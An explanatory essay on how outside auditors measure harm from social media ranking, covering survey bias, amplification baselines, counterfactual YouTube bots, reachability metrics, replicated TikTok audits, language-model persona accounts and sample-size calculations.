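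The wording of a survey question and its answer options can change what the results mean. Someone who doesn't want "tweets like" a certain one may object to its topic, its author or its tone. Milli's team meant to offer five levels of hostility, from "Not at all" to "Extremely", but accidentally offered only yes or no for quoted and replied-to tweets. To combine the answers, they counted even "Slightly" as a yes. But someone who noticed mild hostility might choose "Slightly" on the five-level question and "no" when the only options are yes and no. Concrete questions help because people can answer them more easily. For example, a teenager can more easily say whether a video made her feel worse about her body than whether it was "harmful".

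Non-response can do more damage. Suppose 5% of users had a bad experience, and 20% of them answer the survey compared with 40% of everyone else. The survey will show

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 2.6%,

about half the true figure. If the people who had been hurt were keener to answer than others, the error would go the other way. People who were so upset that they deleted the app won't see a survey inside it at all. An auditor should therefore draw a sample before the period being studied and follow up everyone in it, including those who leave.

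Detecting rare harms also requires large samples. An experiment needs about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad experiences from 4% to 5% at the usual significance level. Piccardi's experiment, with 1,256 people in total, could detect a small average change in feelings but would probably miss a rise like that.

### People the surveys never reach

If the shopkeeper accused on the neighbourhood app doesn't use it, he won't be asked any of these questions. His neighbours might all say that they wanted to see the accusation, didn't regret reading it and thought their time well spent. The audit would then show that users were satisfied but leave out the loss of his business.

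Asking users what they want protects them from their own impulses, but gives no weight to the people they enjoy seeing attacked. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference made users happier but left attacks on their political opponents almost as common as before. Those attacks became much less common only when the researchers added a separate penalty for hostility.

Viewers can still provide indirect evidence about other people. The question about feelings towards the opposing party is partly about third parties, who have to live with their neighbours' contempt. But a two-degree change on a survey scale doesn't show that anyone treated an opponent worse.

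An auditor could also ask the targets. For example, the auditor could draw a random sample of posts that name or show an identifiable person, trace those people whether or not they have accounts, and ask what happened to them. This would find people who never complained, either because they didn't know how or because they had given up. It would need careful ethical review, since some people might first learn from the auditor that strangers have been attacking them.

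An ordinary A/B test wouldn't reveal the harm to the shopkeeper either, because both groups of neighbours share one shop. The app would have to assign whole towns to one ranking or the other. With 20 towns on the old ranking and 20 on a new one, an auditor could compare the takings of local shops or the number of harassment complaints. The experiment would have only 40 independent units, however many people lived in the towns, so it could detect only fairly large effects.

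### Aspirations, slow effects and whole networks

A common objection to asking people what they want is that they describe who they would like to be. A man may ask for documentaries and then watch stunt videos every night. For this reason, economists have often trusted behaviour more than what people say they want.

This objection applies especially to questions about abstract values. It applies less to questions about a tweet on the screen, and less still to questions about whether people regret watching something, because they already know what watching it was like. An auditor can also let people act on what they say. In two experiments reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), with 141 and 250 participants, people set weights for the values they wanted in their feeds and got feeds that reflected their choices. These feeds differed substantially from their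 engagement-based feeds. A longer trial could show whether people keep such settings once the novelty wears off.

If stated preferences were only aspirations, feeds that served them should drive people away. The experts at the platform workshop agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement when they moved hostile posts down, but their study was too small to show whether the lower repost rate was a real effect. The rate was 0.46% in the group with hostile posts moved down and 0.74% in its control group, a difference large enough to matter to a company.

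Effects may also take longer to appear than most experiments last. A week of calmer posts might have no lasting influence, or its influence might grow over a year. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a longer experiment, which ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Researchers assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to one of five alternative rankings or to the platform's own. An experiment of that length can show whether an early change persists for months. Six months is still short compared with a childhood spent on these apps, and researchers can't ethically assign children to a feed they expect to hurt them. To study harms that develop that slowly, auditors have to follow the same people for years and accept weaker evidence about the cause.

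No experiment on individuals can fully capture what ranking does to a whole network. When political parties in Poland wrote angrier posts because Facebook rewarded them, people with chronological feeds could see those posts too. The chronological baseline in the Twitter audit has the same problem. It contains tweets by authors who had learned what the algorithm promoted, and some participants probably followed those authors because the algorithm had recommended them. Comparing this baseline with the algorithmic feed would then understate the algorithm's total effect. The 2020 result on Facebook and Instagram comes from changing some people's feeds while almost everyone else's stayed the same, so it can't show what would have happened if Meta had changed the ranking for the whole country.

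## Did the algorithm cause the exposure, or did the user choose it?

An auditor who finds harmful posts in someone's feed still has to work out how they got there, because past ranking can shape even a chronological feed. Companies such as Meta tend to present a feed as a reflection of what its user likes, and critics reply that the feed helps form those likes. The answer affects the remedy, because if people want the material anyway, they may just search for it after the ranking changes, but if the ranking creates the demand, changing it could prevent the harm.

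In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots that watched gaming or food videos quickly received many more of them. This result can be cited to support both a company's claim that the algorithm is responsive to users and a critic's claim that it amplifies content.

To show that a recommender caused an exposure, an auditor needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. If she would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation didn't cause the visit. Earlier estimates counted every click on a recommendation and attributed roughly 10–30% of site activity to recommenders, which probably overstated their effect. The auditor also has to decide which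 alternative the counterfactual should describe.

### Four baselines for one feed

Suppose that 12% of a teenager's feed consists of dieting videos. The table compares it with four baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Dieting videos in it | Amplification | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts she follows, newest first | 12% | 1 | Selection and ordering, given whom she follows |
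| A new account with no history | 3% | 4 | Everything the recommender does with her history |
| The platform's most popular videos | 6% | 2 | Departure from general popularity |
| A copy of her account that skipped dieting videos last week | 8% | 1.5 | The effect of one week's viewing |

The company can accurately report that its ranking doesn't amplify dieting videos, while a critic accurately reports that it quadruples them.

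The chronological baseline depends on whom a person follows. In an experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one, an amplification ratio of 1.7. Among Republicans and Independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%, a ratio of 1.03.

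The chronological baseline can also move. After seven weeks, people the researchers had switched to the algorithm had 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who stayed on the chronological setting. That is a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%. If such posts made up 30% of the algorithmic feed throughout, its measured amplification would fall from 2 to 1.25 without any improvement in the ranking.

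A new account avoids this problem, but it isn't neutral either. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared how often several recommenders suggested items with content warnings with how often such items appeared in each user's history. A list of the most popular items amplified this content most in one dataset, and random selection did in the other. Personalised recommenders amplified it least in both, so removing personalisation could show some people more of what they avoid. Audits that use only accounts with no history also miss what happens to established users. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, found that most of those studies had not considered personalisation.

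A popularity baseline tests whether a skew merely reflects what people engage with. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used one after its test accounts received feeds that leaned Republican. The researchers modelled which videos TikTok would have recommended based only on measures such as views, likes and followers, then compared the political balance of those videos with the balance they had recorded. This baseline is imperfect because views and likes partly result from earlier recommendations, so a video can look popular this week because TikTok promoted it last week.

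Changing one action gives the clearest evidence of cause. For example, researchers cloned TikTok accounts and had only some of the copies refuse a topic. But this method measures only the effect of that action, and scripted accounts lack a real person's history.

### Bots that copy a real person

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined real viewing histories with changed behaviour. They started with desktop browsing records that the research firm Nielsen gathered from 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. For the main experiment they chose 125 histories of 120 YouTube videos each. Thirty-two came from people who watched mostly centrist channels, and 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right content, a group that accounted for about 1% of all histories.

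1. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same viewing history for all of them.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stopped imitating the person. One always played the "up next" video, one picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the home page.
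4. The researchers scored every video by its channel's political leaning and compared the bots.

They defined the person's preference as

preference = control's score − rule-following bot's score.

A positive number for a far-right viewer means the person's own path was more partisan than the recommendations alone would have been. Videos scored 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

In a regression that accounted for earlier viewing, the baseline gap was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the home page, or between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. Each far-right video in the first 60 added about 0.003 to the "up next" gap, so 20 of them would add about 0.06. The bots differed little for centrist viewers. The gaps also didn't change as the bots watched more videos, which counts against the idea that YouTube leads viewers step by step to more extreme content,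 at least over 60 videos. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The team also measured how long recommendations took to adjust when a bot with a far-right viewing history switched to centrist videos. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones. A few still appeared on the home page after 90, and they faded more slowly there for bots with a longer far-right history.

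Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. Yet in earlier audits, accounts that blindly followed recommendations ended up with more partisan or conspiratorial videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers one explanation, based on a simulation. Following every recommendation leads to niche content, but most users get little out of it and rarely choose it, and the recommender may then show less of it. Recommendations can also be more extreme than an ordinary viewer's choices but milder than those of someone who already watches far-right channels every day.

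The YouTube result has limits. The bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories contained no viewing on phones. YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019, which it claimed cut watch time for "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%, so the result can't show how the older system behaved. The study also measured political leaning rather than harm.

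The word "preference" has a deeper problem, because a person's real path includes videos that she picked from YouTube's recommendations. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are extreme. If a bot picks at random, 10% of the videos it watches will be extreme, compared with 100% for a viewer who always picks an extreme one. The formula attributes all 90 percentage points of difference to her preference, although YouTube recommended every video she clicked. If she would never have searched for these videos, the recommender did cause her exposure, just as it would have caused the visit to the hat page. The experiment shows where recommendations lead someone who stops choosing. To learn what she would have watched without recommendations, researchers would need real people to use YouTube without them.

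Studies of other platforms have used parts of the design. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou, 2024) compared real users' TikTok feeds with those of bots and with a randomised baseline. Gauthier and colleagues recorded two feeds for the same person on X. Neither study paired a real person's later viewing with copies that followed recommendations.

### Reading the gaps

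Suppose an auditor uses the YouTube design to study harmful videos and finds that they make up 40% of what a user watches, 25% of what her rule-following copy watches and 2% of what an account with no history watches.

The 15-point gap between the user and her copy suggests that her choices after they separated brought her more harmful videos than the recommendations alone would have. A company would cite this gap, while a critic would cite the 23-point gap between the copy and the new account. That second gap shows that the recommender gives someone with her history more than 12 times as many harmful videos as a stranger, even after the copy has stopped choosing them.

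Of the 38 points, 23 depend on both the user's history and a system that acts on it. If either were missing, the copy would watch about 2%. We therefore can't use the gaps to hold the user responsible for 15 points and the company for the other 23.

The recommender may have shaped her history. If the auditor could rerun her past year with a chronological feed and she still ended up at 40%, the recommender would have made no overall difference, and the 23 points would reflect a taste she had anyway. If she ended up at 5%, ranking would have raised her exposure by 35 points, and much of the 15-point gap might come from a taste that the feed had helped to create. The auditor's three measurements would be the same in both cases.

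The measurements are still useful for deciding what to change. Whoever is responsible for her history, the company is now recommending harmful videos to an account like hers at more than 12 times the rate for a new one, and it could reduce that rate.

### Could the user have had a different feed?

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, argue that a feed on its own can't show what the algorithm contributed. An Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when Instagram suggests other kinds, will have a narrow feed that suits her. They write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the data on all users that it learned from, and τ is this user's record. Because the feed depends on all three, an auditor who wants to isolate the algorithm's role has to change D or τ and see how the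 output changes.

The auditor first decides which changes to allow, such as altering up to ten of the user's ratings. The auditor then chooses an outcome, usually the next recommendation, and finally turns the results into a number. Akpinar and colleagues apply this procedure to two properties, reachability and stability.

Reachability measures whether a user can change her own recommendations. For an item k, it is

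reachability = max P(A recommends k, given the altered record),

where the maximum covers all the allowed changes to her record. If a video about recovering from an eating disorder has a 1% chance of appearing next, and the best set of ten changed ratings raises this to 20%, its reachability is 20%. An audit for harm can turn the measure round and ask for the lowest chance of a dieting video that she could achieve.

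Stability measures how far other people can change her recommendations:

instability = max d(A(D, τ), A(D′, τ)).

D′ is the same data with a limited number of other users' records altered, and d is the distance between two recommendations. The auditor has to choose d, and might count replacing one breed of dog with another as no change but replacing a dog with a politician as a large change. Stability matters to the shopkeeper in the earlier example because in an unstable system a few accounts could push the false accusation into the feeds of neighbours who had shown no interest in it.

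Real feeds develop over many steps, so *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives each measure a past and a future version. In the paper's example, a user's feed is full of cat videos. Past reachability tests whether her feed would be different today if she had rated the same earlier videos differently. Future reachability tests whether she can change her feed from now on by responding differently, with each response affecting which video comes next. If she turns to dog videos and still gets only cat videos, the system is denying her control over her feed.

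Sharma and colleagues tried the measures on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. When users could change five ratings instead of one, they had more influence over both their own recommendations and other people's. In most pairs of users, one could change the other's recommendations either almost completely or hardly at all, so an average would describe few pairs. A standard recommender, which matches users to films by learned traits, gave people more control over their recommendations than a neural network that processed their ratings in sequence, but it also made those recommendations easier for others to manipulate.

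The paper contradicts itself on whether randomness gives users more control. Its results show much larger gains in reachability when recommendations are less random, but its conclusion states the opposite. The formula supports the results, because each film's chance of recommendation is proportional to exp(β × score), where a higher β means less randomness. If a user's new ratings raise a film's score by 1, the odds of it being recommended over a film whose score hasn't changed are multiplied by about 2.2 when β is 0.8 and about 148 when β is 5.

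On a live platform, an auditor can change what an account does next but can't rewrite a real person's past and retrain the system. Even future reachability takes time to measure. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) studied 68 TikTok users and donated histories covering 2.65 million videos. They found that recommendations did not reflect what users had just done, although many people believe they do. A test that ends after the next few videos could therefore mistake a delay for a lack of control.

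Neither high reachability nor a working "Not interested" button protects a user who wants the harmful videos. If the feed helped create that desire, a measure of the user's control over the feed won't detect the harm.

### When exposure changes what people want

Small changes in taste can add up without any single week looking unusual. Suppose a teenager would choose dieting videos 10% of the time on her own. Each week the feed raises the share she watches to 2 percentage points above what she would choose, and her taste then moves halfway towards what she watched. Her taste rises by 1 point a week and reaches 40% after 30 weeks. In any one week, an auditor would find a gap of only 2 points between what she watched and what she would have chosen, and the recommender's predictions would look accurate.

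People may also drift back towards their original tastes. The model by Chee and colleagues, in which tastes move towards whatever a person last chose, includes a pull of this kind. If the pull in the example closes 5% of the distance each week, her taste stops rising when

0.5 × 2 = 0.05 × (taste − 10),

which gives 30%. It is still three times where she began. Updating the recommender more often may not help. Chee and colleagues proved that a natural method, which alternates between working out a user's tastes and choosing the best recommendations for them, can perform arbitrarily badly.

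Simulations also show that comparing users at a single date can mislead. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the variety in what each simulated user consumed kept falling over time, however much they relied on recommendations. Yet at the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied tastes than those who relied on them less.

These models assume that exposure changes taste, so they can't provide evidence that it does. Some results are evidence against it. Masood and colleagues found that the topics people watched on TikTok changed often and that people liked a change of topic. YouTube's recommendations were milder than the videos heavy far-right viewers chose, so a drift towards the recommendations would have made those viewers more moderate. But their tastes could still have drifted towards the more extreme videos they picked from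 the recommendations.

Experiments with real people have mostly been short. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers built a YouTube-style system that offered people four videos at a time. In one version, most of the four shared the political slant of the last video watched, and in the other they were evenly split. The effects on polarisation were limited, but each person watched at most five videos in one session. An effect of the size in the dieting example would not be detectable over so few videos.

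### An experiment that could settle it

Bots can't show whether a feed changes people's tastes, because they have none. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to randomly assign real people to ranked or unranked feeds, ideally when they first join a platform, and follow them for a year or more. They would record what each feed offered, what people watched and what they said they wanted. At the end, everyone would use the same test feed for a few weeks. Both groups would then be choosing from the same videos, so any difference in their choices would reflect what they had come to like.

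Suppose dieting videos made up 30% of what the ranked group watched during the year and 10% of what the unranked group watched. If both groups chose them 10% of the time on the test feed, ranking had increased exposure without changing tastes. If the ranked group instead chose them 25% of the time, ranking would have changed that group's tastes, as the critics claim. If dieting videos had made up 30% of what both groups watched during the year, the companies would be right that users find these videos without ranking.

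The X experiment comes closest so far. Gauthier and colleagues recorded people's feeds, the accounts they followed and their opinions. People chose to follow new accounts, which suggests that the algorithm changed what they wanted to see. But the experiment was short, only 599 participants supplied their feeds at the end, and there was no shared test feed. The six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X lasted longer, but both experiments recruited existing users, and earlier ranking may already have shaped their tastes.

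## Can test accounts and volunteers stand in for ordinary users?

Outside auditors usually study a personalised feed through scripts or volunteers. The auditor controls everything a script does, so they can run two identical accounts, change one action and see what difference it makes. Volunteers have the friends, moods and sleep routines that scripts lack, as well as years of viewing history that the auditor can't control. Neither group is a random sample of users, because auditors design the scripts and volunteers choose to take part.

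How closely test accounts must resemble ordinary users depends on the claim. One scripted account is enough to show that TikTok can recommend self-harm videos to a new user. To estimate how many teenagers get such videos, an auditor needs accounts that resemble real teenagers in everything that affects the feed.

### Who volunteers

Many people who agree to donate their data never do. In a study of more than 900 German Facebook users, cited in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), about 80% said they were willing, but only about a third of those, or roughly 27% of everyone asked, completed the donation. People who trusted researchers were more likely to agree and to finish. In another study, TikTok users were less likely to finish than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.

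The procedure for donating data may put some people off. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok records. Each had to request the records in the app, then return to the researchers' website to submit them.

Some groups also donate much more readily than others. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes a tool for donating WhatsApp messages, found a donation rate almost three times higher in some groups, such as young men. A gap of that size could hide a badly affected minority. In the earlier example, an auditor needed 149 random donors to be 95% sure of including someone from the worst-affected 2% of users. If people in that group donated at a third of everyone else's rate, the auditor would need about 440. Weighting the sample by age and gender won't fix this if the groups differ in something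 the auditor hasn't measured, such as trust.

### Followed accounts and session length

Auditors who use scripts have to decide how many accounts each script follows and how far it scrolls. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) tested how much those choices matter by building a simulated version of Twitter where they could vary one setting at a time.

The behavioural data came from a browser extension that recorded 16.7 million tweets shown to volunteers, along with 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. The researchers trained models on these records to predict whether a user would like or retweet a tweet. They then simulated feeds for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days. Each feed drew on tweets that a sample of the accounts the user followed had posted or shared in the previous 18 hours. One version ranked tweets by the sum of the predicted chances of a like and a retweet,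 and the other put the newest first.

The table shows the median age of the tweets in each version, in minutes.

| Audit design | Newest first | Ranked by engagement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each account follows 10 to 100 others | 166 | 287 | 121 |
| Accounts follow as many others as real users do | 47 | 271 | 224 |
| 10 tweets per session | 25 | 269 | 244 |
| 50 tweets per session | 67 | 271 | 204 |

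An audit whose test accounts follow few people would find only about half the real difference between a chronological feed and a ranked one. Someone who follows a thousand people always has tweets that are only minutes old, so the two feeds look very different. Three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but in one earlier audit each scripted account followed fewer than 60. The paper's figures and discussion show that following few accounts understates the difference, although one sentence in the paper says the reverse.

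Short sessions exaggerate how much ranking reduces the variety of authors. The reduction was 40% in the first 10 tweets, compared with 30% when sessions varied in length as real ones do. The median real session on a desktop computer was 30 tweets. A script that follows few accounts and scrolls briefly therefore makes two errors in opposite directions, which may not cancel out.

The choice of which users to imitate can also change a political conclusion. Across all the simulated users, ranking by engagement showed tweets from far-right members of parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did. But far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party. Most groups mainly got more of what they already agreed with. However, ranking also showed far-left users more tweets from some far-right politicians, apparently because both were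 hostile to elites.

Auditors can also reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they measure "amplification" by views or by the number of users reached. Among far-left users, ranking increased views of tweets from members of La France Insoumise, a left-wing party, by 34%, but the number of users who saw at least one such tweet fell by 10%.

None of these measures is a harm in itself. The simulation also left out much of the real system. It showed no posts from strangers and didn't learn from what users did next. The behavioural data came from volunteers, so the results may reflect their habits. The simulation is better evidence that the settings matter than of the size of any particular audit's error.

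### Rerunning TikTok audits three years later

If such choices change the results, an auditor would want to know whether others can reproduce those results. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues at KInIT reran experiments from two main studies for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. One was by Boeker and Urman, whose experiments were by then more than three and a half years old, and the other was the comparison of TikTok feeds by Vombatkere and colleagues.

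The team tested location, watch time, likes and follows. Each test used a pair of accounts that differed only in the factor being tested. Each account scrolled through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart.

The work took about nine person-months over five months. Boeker and Urman had published incomplete code, and the link to the other study's code no longer worked. TikTok's page structure changed several times during the work. Ads now made up about a quarter of the videos, and livestreams made up one in twenty, both far more than before. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team had to give up there.

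Several of the earlier findings no longer held.

- The earlier studies had found that following a creator shaped the feed most. In 2025, watching had the strongest effect.
- The earlier studies had found little benefit from watching more than 75% of a video. In 2025, watching a video four times over had a much stronger effect than watching it once.
- Two accounts that behaved identically now had about 10% similarity between their feeds, compared with 35% in the earlier study.

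One result did hold. About 36% of the videos matched an account's assigned interests, within the earlier range of 30% to 50%.

Mosnar and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the change came from TikTok's algorithm, because the videos on the platform and parts of the method had also changed. In some of the original tests, for instance, accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the other videos, and the team corrected this.

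Even the choice of similarity measure can determine whether an auditor concludes that location changes nearly everything in the feed or leaves most of it the same. When the researchers measured the proportion of hashtags two videos shared, accounts in the United States had 25% to 38% similarity, while most accounts elsewhere had about a tenth of that or less. When they counted videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag, the figures rose to 80% to 90% for the American accounts and about 65% for most of the others.

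Some tests that the team repeated soon after the first run gave results that did not differ significantly from the original ones. Findings therefore seem to hold for weeks but not necessarily for three years. Nobody knows when in those three years they stopped being true, so an auditor can't set a standard period for which a finding stays valid. A regulator who relies on an old audit should have someone rerun it first.

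### Likes that may not have counted

After the experiments, the team used European privacy law to request TikTok's records of the test accounts. The viewing histories almost exactly matched the videos the scripts had played, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts.

The same thing happened to people who used TikTok only through its website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. This suggests that the website, rather than TikTok's bot detection, caused the problem. Following a creator on the website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts.

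The recommender may have used a like even if the record of it is missing. Accounts that liked videos on chosen topics at first received fewer of them than accounts that only watched such videos for longer, but later received more. That would be surprising if TikTok had discarded every like, although the comparison includes only a few accounts.

The problem affects some audits more than others. Pecher and colleagues also ran their TikTok accounts in a web browser, but the accounts watched each matching video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. TikTok could have learned their interests from the watching alone. Le and colleagues relied on likes, but ran their program in the app on a real Android phone. An audit that tests only likes or follows through the website is much less reliable. Auditors can check by requesting the account's records, and should do so before reporting that an action had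 no effect.

### Where the account is and how old it is

Auditors often use proxy servers to make an account appear to be in another country. The scripts in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, for example, watched about 500 videos a day through American proxies. Mosnar and colleagues found that some of their own proxies weren't in the advertised country, which may have contributed to the bans on their accounts. It could also have corrupted the results, since a feed recorded as Romanian might have been another country's.

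Escher and colleagues avoided this risk by running their YouTube accounts on computers in Kyrgyzstan. They also used each account only once, so that one test couldn't affect the next. This kept the comparisons clean, but every account was new, whereas an ordinary user's account may be ten years old. The platform has little data about a new account, so the account's declared age or apparent location may affect recommendations more than it would later. Copying a real person's viewing history onto a new account, as in the YouTube experiment with bots, partly solves this problem.

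### Language models as viewers

Some auditors now use language models to make scripts behave more like people. At KInIT, GPT-4.1 only labels the videos, and a fixed rule decides what the account does. On 350 videos that people had labelled, the model got the topic right at least 95% of the time. This test shows that the model can tell a vaccine video from a cooking video, but not that a real viewer would click "like" on every vaccine video she agreed with.

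Other auditors let a language model decide how to respond to each post. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of 5 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey of American political types, and gave each one 80 accounts. For each post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

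Toxic posts made up 3.9% of these accounts' chronological feeds, and their share was 39% higher in the algorithmic feeds. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas and not significant for right-leaning ones. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for both groups.

The team didn't check the accounts' behaviour against that of real people, and its instructions encouraged the model to respond to at least one in every five posts instead of ignoring it. The French volunteers whose records trained the simulated Twitter liked or retweeted fewer than 1% of the tweets they saw. The comparison isn't exact, because the model could also read replies, but its accounts probably gave X far more signals than most people do.

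Morosini and colleagues argue that the imitation doesn't have to be exact when they compare accounts with the same persona. To test the effect of age, for instance, they changed only an account's date of birth. If the model engages with angry posts too often, it does so in both groups, and the error cancels. But this works only if the error is the same size in both. If X shows older users more angry posts and the model engages with those posts too often, the older accounts will drift further toward angry posts than real older users would. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could also affect how much amplification they found.

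Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated viewers with only two real ones in *PersonaAct*. They recorded 1,719 videos that the two people had watched, had a program interview them about their habits and trained a model to predict how long each would watch. The first person watched each video for 7.8 seconds on average, and the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.1 seconds, compared with 6.7 for an untrained model. The second watched for 21.9 seconds on average, and both models were off by 19.1. When the trained agents used Bilibili, a Chinese video site, the variety of topics they saw fell by 20% for one and 40% for the other over 800 videos. With errors that large, it is hard to know whether the two people's own feeds would have narrowed as much.

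Making simulated users more realistic on average wouldn't be enough either. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), an overview of AI agents in recommenders, treats matching real behaviour and matching people's responses to a change as separate parts of a simulator's accuracy. A simulated teenager could match real teenagers' average watching time exactly and still keep scrolling through a run of upsetting videos that would make a real teenager close the app.

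*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that the simulated customer in one popular test of AI agents can't refuse at all and stops only when its goal is met. The test doesn't involve feeds, but audit accounts that scroll for a fixed ten minutes are similarly limited because they can't leave early or stay longer.

### How many accounts are enough

Even perfectly realistic accounts can't support a firm conclusion if there are too few of them. Suppose an auditor finds 3 harmful videos among 200, or 1.5%. If the videos were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be a third of the measured one or nearly three times as high.

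To compare two groups, the auditor needs many more videos. The number needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise from 1.5% to 3% would take about 1,530 videos per group. At 200 videos per account, eight accounts per group would seem to be enough.

But videos in the same feed aren't independent. Once TikTok decides that an account likes dieting videos, it recommends more of them, so the tenth tells the auditor less than the first. The formula for the extra videos needed is

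design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of videos per account and ρ is the correlation between videos in the same feed. If ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The auditor then needs about 7,600 videos per group, or 39 accounts.

At an average rate of 1.5%, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the underlying rates of different accounts have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Longer sessions barely reduce the number of accounts needed. With 1,000 videos per account, the auditor would still need 33 accounts per group, and adding more videos would never bring that number below 31.

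The correlation is much higher when harm is concentrated in a few feeds. In the earlier example, harmful posts made up 75.5% of the feed for 2% of users and 0.5% for everyone else. That gives a correlation of about 0.56, so an auditor learns about as much about the average rate from 200 posts in one user's feed as from two posts in different users' feeds. Volunteers usually differ from one another more than copies of a script do, so an audit with volunteers will usually need more accounts.

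Pooling the videos from a few accounts hides differences between the accounts. Suppose an auditor compares two accounts that like dieting videos with two that don't, and each account watches 800 videos. The first pair gets 48 harmful videos and the second pair gets 24. If the auditor treats all 3,200 videos as independent, the p-value is about 0.004, which looks like strong evidence. But the accounts in the first pair might have received 44 and 4, and those in the second pair 14 and 10. In that case, one of the dieting accounts saw fewer harmful videos than either control, and the whole result depends on the other dieting account.

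KInIT used a test of this kind in its study of advertising to minors, which started with eight accounts. The test treated each ad as a separate observation, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest, although the differences were large. Morosini and colleagues instead calculated the uncertainty in their comparison of X's two feeds by resampling whole personas. Their estimate for toxic posts, an increase of 39%, has a 95% interval from 14% to 70%. The interval is wide for a study that recorded more than 200,000 posts, but the study had only 14 personas.

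### Pairing people with scripts

To find out when scripts can replace people, auditors could compare the two directly. They would draw a random sample of adults, pay them well enough that most take part, and ask each to open a new account in the phone app. For every person, a script would open a matching account on the same kind of phone, in the same town and with the same stated age. It would follow the same accounts and watch the same first 60 videos. A language model trained on that person's past viewing could run a third account. After the first 60 videos, the people would use their accounts as they liked.

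The auditors would then have the people and scripts in half the matched sets make the same change, such as refusing dieting videos. If refusing cut those videos by 80% for the scripts and 75% for the people, scripts would be good enough for testing the refusal button, even if people saw more dieting videos overall. If the cut were 80% for scripts and 15% for people, results from scripts would mislead users. A gap that large would also help explain the conflicting results on refusal buttons. The participants could also donate records from their older accounts, to show whether new accounts behave differently.

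The auditors would need to repeat the comparison, perhaps every three months, with the same instructions and measures. If the results for people and scripts changed together, the likely cause would be a change in the algorithm or the platform's videos. If only the scripts' results changed, the platform might have started treating scripts differently.

With half the sets in each condition, the sample size above implies at least 78 people, and more if their feeds vary more than those of scripted accounts. Repeating the work should take less effort than starting again each time. KInIT keeps its description of what each account should do separate from the code that clicks the buttons, so when TikTok moves a button, the team can repair the code without changing the experiment.

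## How much can an auditor outside the company establish?

Even if scripts behaved exactly like people, an auditor who relied on them couldn't say how many people have a harmful feed. Suppose a test account imitates a teenager who watches every dieting video, and such videos soon make up 40% of its feed. On a platform with 10 million teenage users, about 10,000 have a feed like that if one in a thousand behaves this way, and 500,000 do if one in twenty behaves this way. The company could work out the number from its own records.

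Auditors disagree about how much it matters that outsiders lack the company's internal data. Some think that without it nobody can show how common a harm is or whether the ranking caused it. Others think outside tests are enough to show harm and are the only independent check, because the company doesn't supply the evidence.

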